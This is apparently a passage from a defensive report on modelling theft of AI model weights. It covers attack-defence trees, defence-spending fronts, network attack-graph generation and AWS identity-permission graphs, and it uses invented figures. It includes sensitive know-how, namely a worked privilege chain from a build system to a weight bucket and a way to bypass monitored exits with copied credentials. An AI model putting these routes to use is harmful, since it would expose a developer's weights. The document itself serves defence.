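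A threshold is of little use without some idea of how wrong the label could be. E and T both have a probability threshold of 0.83, but E would have to rise to it from 0.2, which is hard to imagine for a well-tested key service. T could pass it quite easily. Compressing the weights 16-fold would raise T to 0.96, and a thief who used the administrator session to silence the alarm might raise it to 0.9.

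Changing one label at a time also misses the combined effect of several errors. If S were really 0.4 and T were 0.7, neither would cross its own threshold, but {S, T} would have a probability of 0.28, making it likelier than {P}. An analyst should at least test pairs of leaves that appear in the same attack, because experts who underestimate one step may well underestimate another.

Changing the labels cannot reveal a missing branch. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) points out that the calculations are only as good as the tree. If the tree omitted a misconfiguration in the storage bucket that let anyone download a decrypted copy for $50,000, every threshold in the table would be irrelevant.

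Whether an error matters also depends on what the developer would do differently. Suppose it can afford to fix only one route this year and plans to choose the most likely one, the partner's copy. T is then the label most worth checking, and the developer could test it with red-team exercises. Two unnoticed transfers in four exercises would not be enough to confirm the ranking, because the 95% confidence interval runs up to 0.93, well past the threshold. Five in ten would narrow the interval to between 0.19 and 0.81, just enough to keep the partner's copy ranked first if the other labels are right.

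## Adding defences to the tree

A thief who finds one route closed can take another, so knowing which theft is cheapest isn't enough for the developer to decide which defences to buy. To compare defences, the developer needs a model that includes both sides' actions. An attack-defence tree is an attack tree that also includes the defender's measures and the attacker's responses to them.

### Two kinds of node

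Kordy, Mauw and colleagues set out the standard form in *Attack–Defense Trees* (2012), having first presented it in 2010. Every node belongs to either the attacker or the defender. A node can have any number of children of its own kind, which refine it through an AND or OR gate, and one child of the opposite kind, which is its countermeasure. A countermeasure can have its own countermeasure, and so on for as many rounds as the analyst wants. If there are several ways to counter a node, the analyst groups them under a single OR gate.

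In their example, a company that hosts customers' data hires a security guard, who needs keys to every room and so becomes a target. An intruder could bribe the guard, steal the keys, or overpower the guard, which requires both outnumbering the guard and having weapons. Video cameras monitored remotely counter all three attacks. In another branch, the company requires strong passwords to stop intruders from guessing dictionary words. Staff then write the passwords on notes or reuse them on less secure accounts, which gives the intruder two new ways in.

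*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* describes earlier, less flexible "defence trees", in which countermeasures could attach only to leaves. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes another variant, the attack countermeasure tree, which allows countermeasures anywhere in the tree and has separate nodes for detecting an attack and mitigating it. This distinction matters for weights because an alarm on a large transfer doesn't stop the theft unless someone cuts the connection.

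### Which attacks still succeed

An attack-defence tree answers one question: given the defences in place, which attacks still succeed? Three rules are enough to work it out:

- A leaf is true if its owner carries it out or has it in place.
- AND and OR gates work as they do in an attack tree.
- A node with a countermeasure is true if its own goal is achieved and the countermeasure is false.

For the guard, the third rule gives:

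guard effective = guard AND NOT( (bribe OR steal keys OR (outnumber AND weapons)) AND NOT cameras )

An attack succeeds if it makes the root true despite the defences the developer has chosen. With no defences, the tree is an ordinary attack tree.

These rules show only whether an attack is possible. If a thief has to open three doors with the same key, the rules treat the three doors as one, which would be wrong for working out how long the theft takes. Kordy and colleagues therefore allow other interpretations of the same tree. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) proved in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that, when trees are used to show whether an attack is possible, each tree can be converted into a game in which two players take turns and one wins, and each such game can be converted into a tree.

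### Giving each side its own costs

For years, analysts assigned values only to the attacker's steps. Even *Pareto Efficient Solution of Attack-Defence Trees* (2015), which weighs several measures at once, deals with trade-offs such as an attack's cost against its probability. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the defender a separate attribute. This attribute can be a different kind of quantity from the attacker's, so an analyst can weigh the developer's spending against the skill or time the thief needs.

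In this model, the defender moves first. For a set of defences *D*, the optimal attack response is the cheapest set of steps that still makes the root true, and its cost is infinite if no such set exists. The defender wants to spend little and to make that response expensive. The Pareto front lists every level of defence spending at which the optimal response becomes more expensive.

For the weights example, suppose that blocking each leaf would cost the developer the following. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

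| Leaf | A defence that might block it | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| S | Login keys that a thief cannot copy | 2 |
| C | Credentials that expire within minutes | 1 |
| E | A rebuilt key service | 2 |
| T | An automatic cut-off for large transfers | 4 |
| H | Stronger isolation of the inference hosts | 3 |
| I | Vetting, and a second person for every access to the weights | 5 |
| M | Searches at the exit | 1 |
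| P | Moving the partner's copy to guarded servers | 2 |

The method of Copae and colleagues works upwards from the leaves, as for a plain attack tree, but each node carries a list of pairs instead of one value. Each pair gives an amount of defensive spending and the cost of the cheapest attack that still succeeds against it. At the attacker's gates, the analyst combines attack costs as before but adds up the defensive spending, even at an OR gate, because the defender has to guard every option. The analyst then removes any pair that requires as much defensive spending as another without raising the cost of the attack.

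This works only if no leaf has two parents, so the example needs its rewritten form, in which each leaf appears once. For the part of the tree that contains T, the list is:

- $0: the cheapest attack costs $500,000
- $2 million, blocking S: $700,000
- $3 million, blocking S and C: $800,000
- $4 million, blocking T: no attack remains

For the research cluster and the partner's copy together, it is:

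- $0: $700,000
- $2 million, blocking P: $1 million
- $3 million, blocking P and M: no attack remains

These two lists meet at the root's OR gate and give twelve combinations, of which five survive:

| Spending ($ million) | Leaves blocked | Cheapest remaining attack | Its cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | {S, T} | 500 |
| 2 | S | {C, E, T} or {P} | 700 |
| 5 | S, C, P | {H, T} | 800 |
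| 6 | T, P | {I, M} | 1,000 |
| 7 | T, P, M | None | None |

The set {T, P, M} is a control cut, and no other control cut in this tree is cheaper. If the developer spends only $6 million on defences, the cheapest theft costs exactly what an OC3 team can spend, so even a developer that plans only for such teams has reason to spend $7 million.

### Why buying one control at a time can waste money

The best purchases for $5 million and $6 million have only P in common. Once the developer blocks the transfer, a thief who has to send the file over the network gains nothing from the stolen session or the storage credential, so spending $3 million to block them adds no protection.

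Suppose the developer buys the best protection it can afford each year, so it blocks S first, then C and P. To raise the cheapest theft to $1 million, it then has to block H for another $3 million, bringing the total to $8 million instead of $6 million. Stopping every attack would cost $9 million instead of $7 million.

A rule that each purchase must show an improvement would do even worse. After S, the two cheapest attacks tie at $700,000. Blocking only C leaves the attack on the partner's copy at $700,000, and blocking only P leaves the attack on the storage bucket at $700,000, so neither purchase shows an improvement until the developer makes the other. The rule would also count against T, because T costs twice as much as S and, as a first purchase, raises the cheapest attack to the same $700,000. The developer avoids these mistakes by deciding what it will eventually spend and working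 back from that point on the front.

The right order also depends on the measure. If the developer wants to reduce the probability of the likeliest attack, the best purchases are:

| Spending ($ million) | Leaves blocked | Probability of the likeliest remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.25 |
| 2 | P | 0.15 |
| 6 | T, P | 0.14 |
| 7 | T, P, M | None remains |

Each of these purchases contains the one before, so a developer that starts with the partner's copy wastes nothing.

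A third aim is to stop as many attacks as possible. *How well can I secure my system?* (Kordy and Wideł, 2017) describes a program that takes a fixed budget and finds the defences that leave the fewest attacks open, minimise the worst damage or maximise what the thief has to spend. To leave the fewest attacks open, a developer with $5 million would block T and M, which stops four of the five minimal attacks, more than any other defences within that budget. Counting attacks is a poor guide here, because the one left open is {P}, the most likely of the five, and a thief needs only one.

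### A defence that the thief can switch off

The front above has no counter-countermeasures. Suppose that an administrator can turn off the cut-off for large transfers, so that a thief with a stolen administrator session can do the same. The transfer then succeeds if:

T AND NOT( cut-off AND NOT S )

The cut-off still stops {C, E, T} and {H, T}, but {S, T} gets past it for the same $500,000 as before. Spending $6 million on T and P would therefore leave the cheapest theft exactly where it was. The front becomes:

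| Spending ($ million) | Leaves blocked | Cheapest remaining attack ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 500 |
| 2 | S | 700 |
| 5 | S, C, P | 800 |
| 8 | S, C, H, P (or S, T, P) | 1,000 |
| 9 | S, C, H, M, P (or S, T, M, P) | None |

Because administrators can turn off the alarm, stopping every attack now costs $2 million more. This also reverses the advice on what to buy first, so blocking S first is no longer a mistake. If the developer can prevent administrators from turning off the alarm for less than $2 million, it should do so and go back to the first plan.

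### Larger trees

In the altered tree, S is again both a way into the storage bucket and a way past the cut-off, so the leaf-to-root method could count it twice. For trees with shared nodes, Copae and colleagues use a binary decision diagram that puts all the questions about defences before any about attacks, because the thief is assumed to see the defences before choosing an attack. The analyst handles the questions about attacks as before. At each question about defences, the analyst keeps the pairs from both answers and discards any pair that another beats.

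The team tested both methods on random trees, because companies rarely publish large real ones. Checking every combination of defences and attacks took nearly 10,000 seconds for some trees with fewer than 50 nodes. For trees of 300 to 325 nodes, the leaf-to-root method took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagram about 1,000 seconds. Both methods are slow in the worst case, because all 2ⁿ choices of *n* defences can be on the front.

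In practice the front may have only a few points. The team's case study, a tree for stealing money through a cash machine or online banking, has three. In arbitrary units, the cheapest theft costs the attacker 80 with no defences, 90 if the defender spends 20, and 140 if the defender spends 50. An earlier analysis of the same tree found only the 140 figure because it assumed a defender with unlimited money. When the team counted a shared phishing step twice, the three attack costs came out as 90, 150 and 165, which again made the defender look safer.

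A tree's shape can affect how long the analysis takes more than its size does. Kordy and Wideł's program took over 20 minutes on a 28-node tree with 8,191 possible attack strategies, but less than a second on a 500-node tree with 23 strategies.

### Thieves who don't know the defences

The thief in this model chooses after the defender, and so knows all the defences. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) associates such knowledge with a failure of secrecy, such as an insider or a leak. It also studies an attacker who has only probabilistic beliefs about the defences and one who knows nothing about them. An informed thief is a sensible default assumption for weights, because many of the people who could steal them help run the systems that protect them.

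Assuming that the attacker sees everything is also the cautious choice. Khakpour and Parker (2022) note in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* that a defender who can beat such an attacker can also beat one who sees less. In their own games, the defender notices only some of the attacker's moves but can respond to those during the attack. The developer in Copae and colleagues' model never responds, because it makes every choice before the thief starts.

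The cautious assumption leaves out the benefits of deception. In *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020), the attacker does not know which machines are honeypots (decoys) and may mistake one for a critical host. A developer could similarly store a large encrypted file of random numbers beside the real weights. That file would show no benefit on the spending front, because the thief in the model knows which file is real.

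### Defences that only slow a thief

In the model, a defence also either works completely or not at all. Many controls on weights are only partial. A tighter limit on outbound data, for example, makes T less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. Copae and colleagues leave partial defences to future work.

*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models defences that delay the attacker. Each attempt on a control takes time and has some probability of success, which never rises after a failure. After a set number of failures, the control locks the attacker out. The attacker can switch to another route at any point. A theft that takes time *t* is worth e^(−λ*t*) to the attacker, where λ sets how quickly the value falls. The defender has a fixed amount of delay to divide among the controls.

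The freedom to switch makes a large difference. In one of their examples, with λ = 1, the attacker can choose a route that is sure to succeed and takes 2.5 units of time, or spend 1 unit opening a gateway to 20 controls. Trying each control takes 0.1 units and succeeds with probability 0.1. An analyst who lists the routes through the gateway as 20 separate paths, each with its own gateway to open, would expect the attacker to prefer the sure route, worth 0.082. An attacker who opens the gateway once and tries the controls in turn can expect 0.177, more than twice as much.

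Tan and colleagues prove that an attacker can do as well as possible by scoring each available control and always trying the one with the highest score. Their program calculated the scores in under 15 seconds for every network they tested, while a standard solver failed to finish any of the networks in 15 minutes. Finding a good way to spread the delay took between 11 minutes and 2.7 hours on eight processor cores, for networks of 11 to 600 controls.

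The fast method does not cover AND gates whose steps can happen in any order. Allowing them alongside OR gates makes the attacker's problem NP-hard. The weights example has such gates, so an analyst would have to impose an order, for instance by assuming that the thief gets the storage credential before attacking the key service.

### Uncertain costs

Computing the front also assumes that every cost is known. Kordy and Wideł show that changing one figure can change the best choice of defences. In their example, Bob has 50 minutes to learn how to protect a computer password. Disk encryption with a password takes 20 minutes to learn, encryption with a key file takes 30, and security training takes 25. The best choice is the training and encryption with a password, which together stop all four attacks that Bob can prevent. If the training took 45 minutes, the best choice would be the two kinds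 of encryption, which stop three.

The methods from Buldas and colleagues for missing figures and from Dang and colleagues for fuzzy ones predate the spending front and apply to attack trees without defences. For a front, the analyst can again look for the figure at which the decision changes. In the original example, the plan that starts with S wastes money only if blocking T costs less than $6 million, so the developer doesn't need an exact price for the cut-off, only enough quotes to be confident that it costs less than $6 million. The cost of stopping every attack is less uncertain than the rest of the front because it depends only on the developer's own prices, not on a guess about what a thief would pay.

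## Generating attack graphs from network data

The example tree has only one attack on the research cluster, in which an insider carries the weights out. Checking the tree against RAND's categories showed that it has no leaf for an intruder who reaches the cluster over the network. To fill that gap by hand, an analyst would have to work out which machines every machine in the building can connect to and what a thief could do from there.

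A program can generate an attack graph from data on the machines in a network, the connections the network allows between them, the known flaws in their software, and the accounts on them. It also needs a set of rules that each state the conditions for one kind of attack and its result.

### Three machines and three rules

Suppose part of the cluster consists of a researcher's workstation, a job scheduler that assigns training runs to machines, and a storage server that holds the weights. The program starts with eight facts:

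| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| The thief runs code on the workstation | The analyst's assumption |
| The workstation can connect to the scheduler's job service | Firewall settings |
| The workstation can connect to the scheduler's login service | Firewall settings |
| The job service runs with administrator rights | Scan of the scheduler |
| The job service has a flaw that lets a remote user run code | Scan of the scheduler, matched against a public list of flaws |
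| The workstation holds a saved administrator login for the scheduler | Scan of the workstation |
| The storage server shares the weights folder with the scheduler | Scan of the storage server |
| The scheduler can connect to the storage server's file service | Firewall settings |

The three rules below are simplified from those of the program MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), with one added for saved logins. The thief gains what comes before "if" when everything after it is true. Capital letters stand for any machine (A, B), user (U, V), service (S) or folder (F).

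```
Exploit:        runs_code(B, U)  if  runs_code(A, V), connects(A, B, S),
                                     runs_as(B, S, U), flaw(B, S)
Saved login:    runs_code(B, U)  if  runs_code(A, V), saved_login(A, B, U),
                                     connects(A, B, login)
Shared folder:  can_read(B, F)   if  runs_code(A, admin), shares(B, F, A),
                                     connects(A, B, files)
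```

The program applies every rule to every fact it has, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears:

1. The exploit rule and the saved-login rule both give the thief administrator rights on the scheduler.
2. With those rights, the shared-folder rule lets the thief read the weights.
3. Another round adds nothing, so the program stops.

The storage server has no flaw, and the workstation can't connect to it. Someone who checked the three machines separately would have no reason to worry about the storage server.

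MulVAL's rules are written in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules, and total 393 lines. Each rule describes a kind of attack, so a newly published flaw usually requires adding a fact but not changing the rules. On a real network with 700 users, MulVAL found that a flaw in an image library let outsiders access users' files, and the administrators patched it. They left three other flaws on the same machines unpatched because an attacker would have needed a local account, and only trusted people had one. An AI developer that counts insiders among its possible thieves could not leave flaws unpatched for that reason.

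### From network states to single facts

Earlier designs used similar data but built far larger graphs. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed building the graph by matching a library of attack templates with a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. Each node represented a stage of an attack and recorded the machines and access the attacker had gained and anything the attacker had changed. Each edge was a single action with a probability, time or cost attached, so a standard shortest-path method could find the easiest attacks. Because these values were estimates, the paper recommended looking at all the nearly shortest paths together. A path could also combine pieces of several known attacks into one that nobody had described.

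Sheyner and colleagues took a more formal approach in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). They used a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. In their example, the intruder reached that state by gaining full control of a database machine without raising an alarm. A model checker normally reports one sequence of steps that leads to the forbidden state. Sheyner's team modified theirs to return all such sequences, and proved that the resulting graph contained every successful attack in the model and only states from which the intruder could still succeed. They considered it impractical to draw such graphs by hand beyond about a hundred nodes.

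The model checker slowed sharply on larger networks because each additional flaw can double the number of states. If a thief can exploit ten flaws in any order, every subset of the ten is a different state, which makes 1,024 states. In *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, Lippmann and Ingols (2005) report that the model checker took five seconds on a network of four machines. With five machines and eight flaws, it took two hours according to one passage of the review and three according to another. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran the same software on ten machines with five flaws each, which took about 15 minutes and produced a graph of 10 million edges.

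Ammann and colleagues avoided this growth in 2002 by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained. The order of independent steps then doesn't matter, and the program only has to record whether the thief can ever gain each kind of access. For the ten flaws, that means ten facts instead of 1,024 states. The method was still slow on large networks. Ou and colleagues estimated that the work could grow with the sixth power of the number of machines, so doubling the network could require 64 times the work, though they called this a very conservative estimate. Lippmann and Ingols found that no system had analysed more than 20 machines by 2005, when large organisations needed graphs covering 10,000 to 100,000.

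MulVAL makes the same assumption. Its most demanding rule involves two machines, so the number of combinations to try grows only with the square of the network's size. In the 2005 tests, the analysis took 0.22 seconds for 200 machines, 3.85 seconds for 1,000 and 15.8 seconds for 2,000. These times exclude the scan, which took about four minutes per machine but could run on all machines at once.

The first version of MulVAL could list separate attack paths but not draw the whole graph, and the list became unmanageable on a real network of only 20 machines. The 2006 version records each use of a rule and joins the records into one graph. It handled a network of 1,000 machines that could all connect to one another, using nearly all of a desktop computer's 1 GB of memory. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) describes another design, which scales almost linearly with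 the size of a typical network.

Lippmann and Ingols suggest treating machines with the same flaws and the same connections as one, which can reduce the work further. This should suit an AI developer, which may have thousands of inference hosts running identical software. The risk is that grouping hides the one misconfigured host a thief needs.

### Larger graphs, and thieves who lose access

Some analysts still want the full graph of network states, because it shows the order of events and what the thief holds at each moment. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, used a high-performance computing cluster to build one for an ordinary network of 150 servers and workstations, a fifth of which had a flaw. The graph had 5.9 million states and 56.6 million edges, and took up 13.5 gigabytes.

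Two 40-processor machines in the cluster built the graph in 137 seconds, spending about half of that time merging the two partial graphs. Adding a third and fourth machine made the run slower because all the partial graphs had to be sent to one machine for merging. The extra machines spread the demand for memory but don't stop the number of states from growing.

The assumption that attackers keep their access can also be wrong. For example, a thief whose exploit crashes the job scheduler loses the route through it. Ou and colleagues argued in 2006 that this rarely matters, because a program can ignore such details and still find the configuration faults that make an attack possible. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and lets attacks remove conditions as well as add them. It uses a hypergraph, in which one edge can start from several nodes, so an attack can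 depend on conditions on two different machines. The complete hypergraph would be enormous, so SPEAR translates the network into a planning problem, and planning software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the target.

Without the assumption that attackers never lose access, deciding whether any attack exists is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. SPEAR's running times reflect this, although they also include the search for changes that would stop the attacks. On a test network of six servers, SPEAR took between 7 seconds and a little over 4 minutes to find two different ways to protect one server completely. Finding two ways to make the shortest attack at least two steps longer took up to nearly nine hours. On random networks of 10 to 30 machines, SPEAR's faster search method took between 4 and 44 minutes on average to find a way to protect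 one machine completely. MulVAL is therefore more practical for a large cluster, and SPEAR for a few machines where an attacker's loss of access would change the outcome.

### Turning the graph into a tree

A MulVAL graph is close to an attack tree. Each derived fact works like an OR gate, because any one of several rules may establish it, and each use of a rule works like an AND gate, because all its conditions must hold. The input facts are the leaves. Ou and colleagues describe their graph as a special case of Schneier's attack tree, and their program can print it as an outline, with a cross-reference wherever two branches share a node.

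The graph of the three machines has 13 nodes: eight starting facts, two derived facts and three uses of rules. But "the scheduler can connect to the file service" is a condition of the network, so it cannot be a leaf. The analyst sets aside the conditions that already hold and names the thief's actions:

- Take the copy on the research cluster over the network (AND)
  - Get code running on the researcher's workstation
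  - Take over the scheduler (OR)
    - Exploit the job service
    - Use the saved login
  - Read the weights from the shared folder
  - **T** Complete a bulk transfer unnoticed

The analyst has to add the transfer because the rules stop once the thief can read the file. The transfer can reuse leaf T only if the cluster's data leaves through the same monitored exit. The conditions are still worth keeping in a separate list because the developer can change most of them. For example, deleting the saved login removes one of the two ways to take over the scheduler.

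Loops need more care because a tree cannot contain them. A thief with administrator access can change any program on a machine, and a thief who can change programs can gain administrator access by planting one that an administrator will run. Each ability leads to the other, but a thief who starts with neither can't use the loop to get either. Deleting every edge that closes a loop can also delete real attacks. Ou and colleagues propose removing administrator access from the graph and checking whether the graph generator can still derive the ability to change programs. If it can't, using that ability to derive administrator access is circular, and the generator can delete that edge. They left this test for later versions of the generator.

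Eze, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis*, describe a method for graphs in which each edge is a move that takes a known time. It is meant for defenders who have seen an intruder once and don't know where the intruder is heading. After choosing a likely target, the method keeps a node *v* only if the intruder could pass through it within the time limit *L*:

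time(start, *v*) + time(*v*, target) ≤ *L*

It then lists every route without loops that fits the limit. Each route becomes an ordered AND of its steps, and an OR gate joins the routes. The team tried it on two invented sites, where the nodes are rooms and corridors, and on a network of smart devices:

| Graph | Nodes before | Nodes after | Routes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office building | 11 | 7 | 1 |
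| Industrial site, first of five cases | 42 | 9 | 4 |
| Smart devices, one of ten cases | 422 | 66 | 8 |

The largest graph represents only 50 real devices, and the team assumed how long each step would take. The team did not measure the method's running time, which depends mainly on the number of routes. That number can grow exponentially. If a thief has to pass through 20 stages and can choose between two machines at each, those 40 machines give more than a million routes. MulVAL's outline avoids this growth by writing each shared part of the routes only once.

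A list of single routes also misses some thefts of weights. To use the encrypted file in the storage bucket, a thief needs both the file and a working attack on the key service, and may get them from machines that do not lie on one route. A graph with AND gates can represent such a theft.

### What the data leave out

These graphs contain only published flaws. MulVAL partly addresses this by assuming an undiscovered flaw in each program in turn and running the analysis again. For 1,000 machines running 20 different programs, this took 12 seconds when assuming one flaw at a time and 273 seconds when assuming two at a time. If the developer patches the job service and deletes the saved login, the graph no longer shows a path to the weights, but assuming one new flaw in the job service brings the path back.

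A newly published flaw enters the graph only after a delay. According to *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026), suppliers of cloud security tools take hours to days to send customers the rules for detecting a new flaw, and longer if a person has to write them. Pathak proposes generating the rules automatically from public catalogues and the customer's inventory, but this would still miss attacks that no catalogue lists.

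MulVAL also left out flaws that only leak or alter data, because the public database it used did not record which data they affected. It could handle 169 of the 202 flaws on file for one version of Linux. The omission may be tolerable for most networks, but it matters more for model weights, because a flaw that leaks an inference host's memory could expose them without giving the thief control of anything.

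Scans can miss connections and whole machines. Lippmann and Ingols warn that scanning can severely underestimate the connections possible between machines, because a firewall may treat each source address differently or change its rules with the time of day. They recommend reading the configuration files of the firewalls and routers instead. When Ou and colleagues tried the MulVAL scanner on 47 machines around the world, they could log in to 39 and install it on 33, and only 29 had responded when they stopped after 15 minutes. If a scan missed the job scheduler in this way, the graph would leave out the path to the weights that runs through it.

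Generated graphs leave out people and buildings unless an analyst adds them. Phillips and Swiler's attacker profile could include physical access, and their network description could record whether staff choose their own passwords, but someone had to enter both by hand. Scanners cannot detect that an employee is in debt or that a loading door doesn't lock, so {I, M} would not appear in the graph. Neither would {P}, because the developer cannot scan its partner's network. The attacks on the storage bucket depend mostly on cloud permissions, which these rules do not cover. Only {H, T} remains of the example's five minimal attacks, and a scan would reveal H only if the inference host had a known flaw.

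## Mapping identities and permissions in the cloud

A thief who goes after the storage bucket may not need a software flaw. Anyone with valid credentials can send commands to a cloud provider's systems, and the permissions attached to those credentials determine which commands work. If a thief controls an account that can edit a program, and the program runs with wider permissions than the account, the thief can use the program's permissions too. Each step looks like ordinary administration, and a scanner that checks software for known flaws would not detect it.

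An identity graph shows such routes. Its nodes are users, roles, machines and data, and its edges are permissions and trust relationships.

### From office networks to the cloud

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used such a graph to study "identity snowball attacks". When an employee logs in to an office computer, the computer keeps a ticket that lets it act on the employee's behalf. An intruder who takes over that computer can use the ticket on every other machine the employee administers, collect more tickets there, and repeat. The login system trusts the computer by design, so the intruder doesn't need to exploit a weakness in it.

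An edge in their graph means that the first node can control the second. A computer controls the accounts logged in to it, an account can do whatever its groups can do, and both accounts and groups control the machines they administer. In an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, an intruder who took over almost any machine could then take over many others. The team's software proposed changes to permissions and login habits that reduced the number of machines able to start a large-scale attack by 96% and required only a few hours of an administrator's time. The team analysed only one organisation in detail, because such data would show an intruder how to attack the organisation.

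BloodHound, a program from the security company SpecterOps, applies the same idea to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and machines. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* gives the example of a help desk that can reset Bob's password. An intruder with a help-desk account can reset the password, log in as Bob and use his permissions. BloodHound therefore draws an edge from the help desk to Bob and searches for chains of such edges.

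Later versions cover Microsoft's cloud, where the Russian group Midnight Blizzard used an unintended chain of permissions against Microsoft. Defenders can also use a graph to measure the effect of a change before making it. In one test environment in Microsoft's cloud, 15 of the 24 users (62%) had a path to the most powerful role, Global Administrator. Deleting one edge from the graph lowered that to 13 users (54%). Researchers had set up the permissions for the test, so these figures are weak evidence about real companies.

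### How to compute one edge in Amazon's cloud

In an office network, one lookup can establish an edge, such as Alice's membership in a group. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, whether an edge exists depends on several documents that different teams may own. In AWS, a "principal" is anything that can make a request, such as a user or a role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily.

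| Document | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Allows or denies actions by that principal |
| Resource policy | A bucket, function or key | Allows or denies access by the principals it names |
| Trust policy | A role | Sets who may take on the role |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Caps what identity policies can allow |
| Service control policy | Accounts in an organisation | Caps what principals in those accounts can do |
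| Resource control policy | Accounts in an organisation | Caps what anyone can do to resources in those accounts |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Caps what that session can do |

AWS refuses a request unless something allows it, and one explicit denial in any of these documents overrides every permission. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, identity and resource policies within one account add up, while the caps intersect. If a role gets its access only from identity policies, and no session policy applies, the result is:

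effective permissions = (identity policies ∩ boundary ∩ service control policies ∩ resource control policies) − explicit denials

SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) shows why the caps matter. In its example, a deployment role's identity policy lets it create functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand, and assign any role to them. If only that policy applied, whoever holds the deployment role could create a function, give it an administrator's role and run any code as an administrator. But the deployment role's boundary lists only creating functions, updating them and writing logs. Leaving out role assignment is enough to block it, because a permission must appear in both the policy and the boundary, so there is no edge. A tool that read only identity policies would report a path that does not exist.

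The formula has exceptions. As AWS (2025) documents, if a bucket policy names a user in the same account directly, a boundary that merely omits the action does not block that user. The way identity and resource policies combine also depends on the service and on whether the request crosses from one account to another:

| Action | Within one account | From another account |
|---|---|---|
| Read a bucket | Identity policy or bucket policy | Both |
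| Change or run a function | Identity policy or function policy | Both |
| Take on a role | Trust policy, plus identity policy unless the trust policy names the principal directly | Both |
| Use an encryption key | Key policy, which may leave the decision to identity policies | Both |

The last column follows from AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, which explains that AWS evaluates such a request once in each account and requires both to allow it.

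AWSHound is a free tool that collects AWS data for BloodHound. SpecterOps says it requires both the identity policy and the trust policy to allow a user to assume a role, even when the user and role are in the same account. But AWS's *AssumeRole* states that within one account, a trust policy that names the user is enough by itself. If AWSHound works as SpecterOps describes, it would miss a real edge wherever a user relies on the trust policy alone.

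A trust policy can also name a whole account, which AWS warns may let in more principals than intended. An identity policy can similarly use a wildcard in place of a role's name. AWS's *Grant a user permissions to switch roles* explains that a user with such a policy can assume any role in any account that trusts the user's own account. When the two settings are combined, a user can assume a role even though the trust policy doesn't name the user and the identity policy doesn't name the role.

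Some permissions depend on details known only when someone makes a request, such as the sender's network address or whether the sender used a second login factor. AWSHound treats these details as unknown. It keeps any permission it can't rule out and ignores any denial it can't confirm, so it sometimes draws paths that a thief could not use. It records the conditions on each edge so that an analyst can check them.

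### AWSHound and BloodHound's AWS extension

AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, and BloodHound's path search follows only 36 of them. The rest record facts that don't give an attacker control by themselves. For example, when a role's trust policy names a principal, AWSHound draws an edge that the search ignores. It adds a second edge, which the search follows, only if the principal can assume the role.

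Other edges combine several permissions. A principal can take control of the whole account if it can create a role, attach an administrator policy to it and assume the role, although none of those permissions is enough alone. AWSHound draws one edge from that principal to the account, so readers don't have to spot the combination themselves.

SpecterOps reports that one run covered more than 500 accounts and produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in about 15 minutes of processing. The company also sells BloodHound Enterprise and announced an AWS extension for it in July 2026. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) says the extension covers more than 20 types of resource and over 150 relationships, and claims that false positives are "near zero". All these figures come from SpecterOps, and the announcement gives no test results for the false-positive claim.

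AWSHound has some limits that matter for model weights:

- It does not collect data on storage buckets unless the analyst turns that on.
- It lists at most 1,000 objects in each bucket, so a weight file may be missing from the graph if it shares a bucket with thousands of checkpoints.
- It does not connect to Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers, so it cannot see permissions inside a Kubernetes cluster.
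- It does not yet cover Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts other companies' models.

### A path from the build system to the weights

Suppose that the example developer has a development account and a production account in AWS, and that the production account holds the bucket with the main weight file. The build system, which compiles and tests software, has an identity in the development account. The path runs as follows:

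| Move | What has to allow it |
|---|---|
| The build identity edits a packaging function | The build identity's policy or the function's policy |
| The function's code acts as the packaging role | Nothing more, because AWS gives a running function its role's credentials |
| The packaging role takes on a deployment role in the production account | The packaging role's policy and the deployment role's trust policy |
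| The deployment role reads the weight file | The deployment role's policy or the bucket policy, plus permission to use the key |

The boundary and the organisation-wide caps must also allow each action. Kohler (2026), SpecterOps' chief product officer, presents a similar chain as representative in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*. Kohler points out that no single policy in the chain gives the development account access to production. Each permission also has a plausible reason, since a build system has to update functions and a deployment role has to read the model it deploys.

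The example tree has no leaf for this theft. Suppose that taking over the build identity, B, is as hard as obtaining the storage-reader credential, so it costs $100,000 and succeeds with probability 0.6. The attack {B, T} would then cost $300,000 and succeed with probability 0.3, making it cheaper and more likely to succeed than any of the five minimal attacks in the tree.

The transfer might also be easier than T's label suggests. A thief can copy the deployment role's temporary credentials to another computer and download the file from there, bypassing the developer's monitored exit. The developer can prevent this by setting the bucket to accept requests only from the developer's network. Without that restriction, the 0.5 for T does not apply to the bucket.

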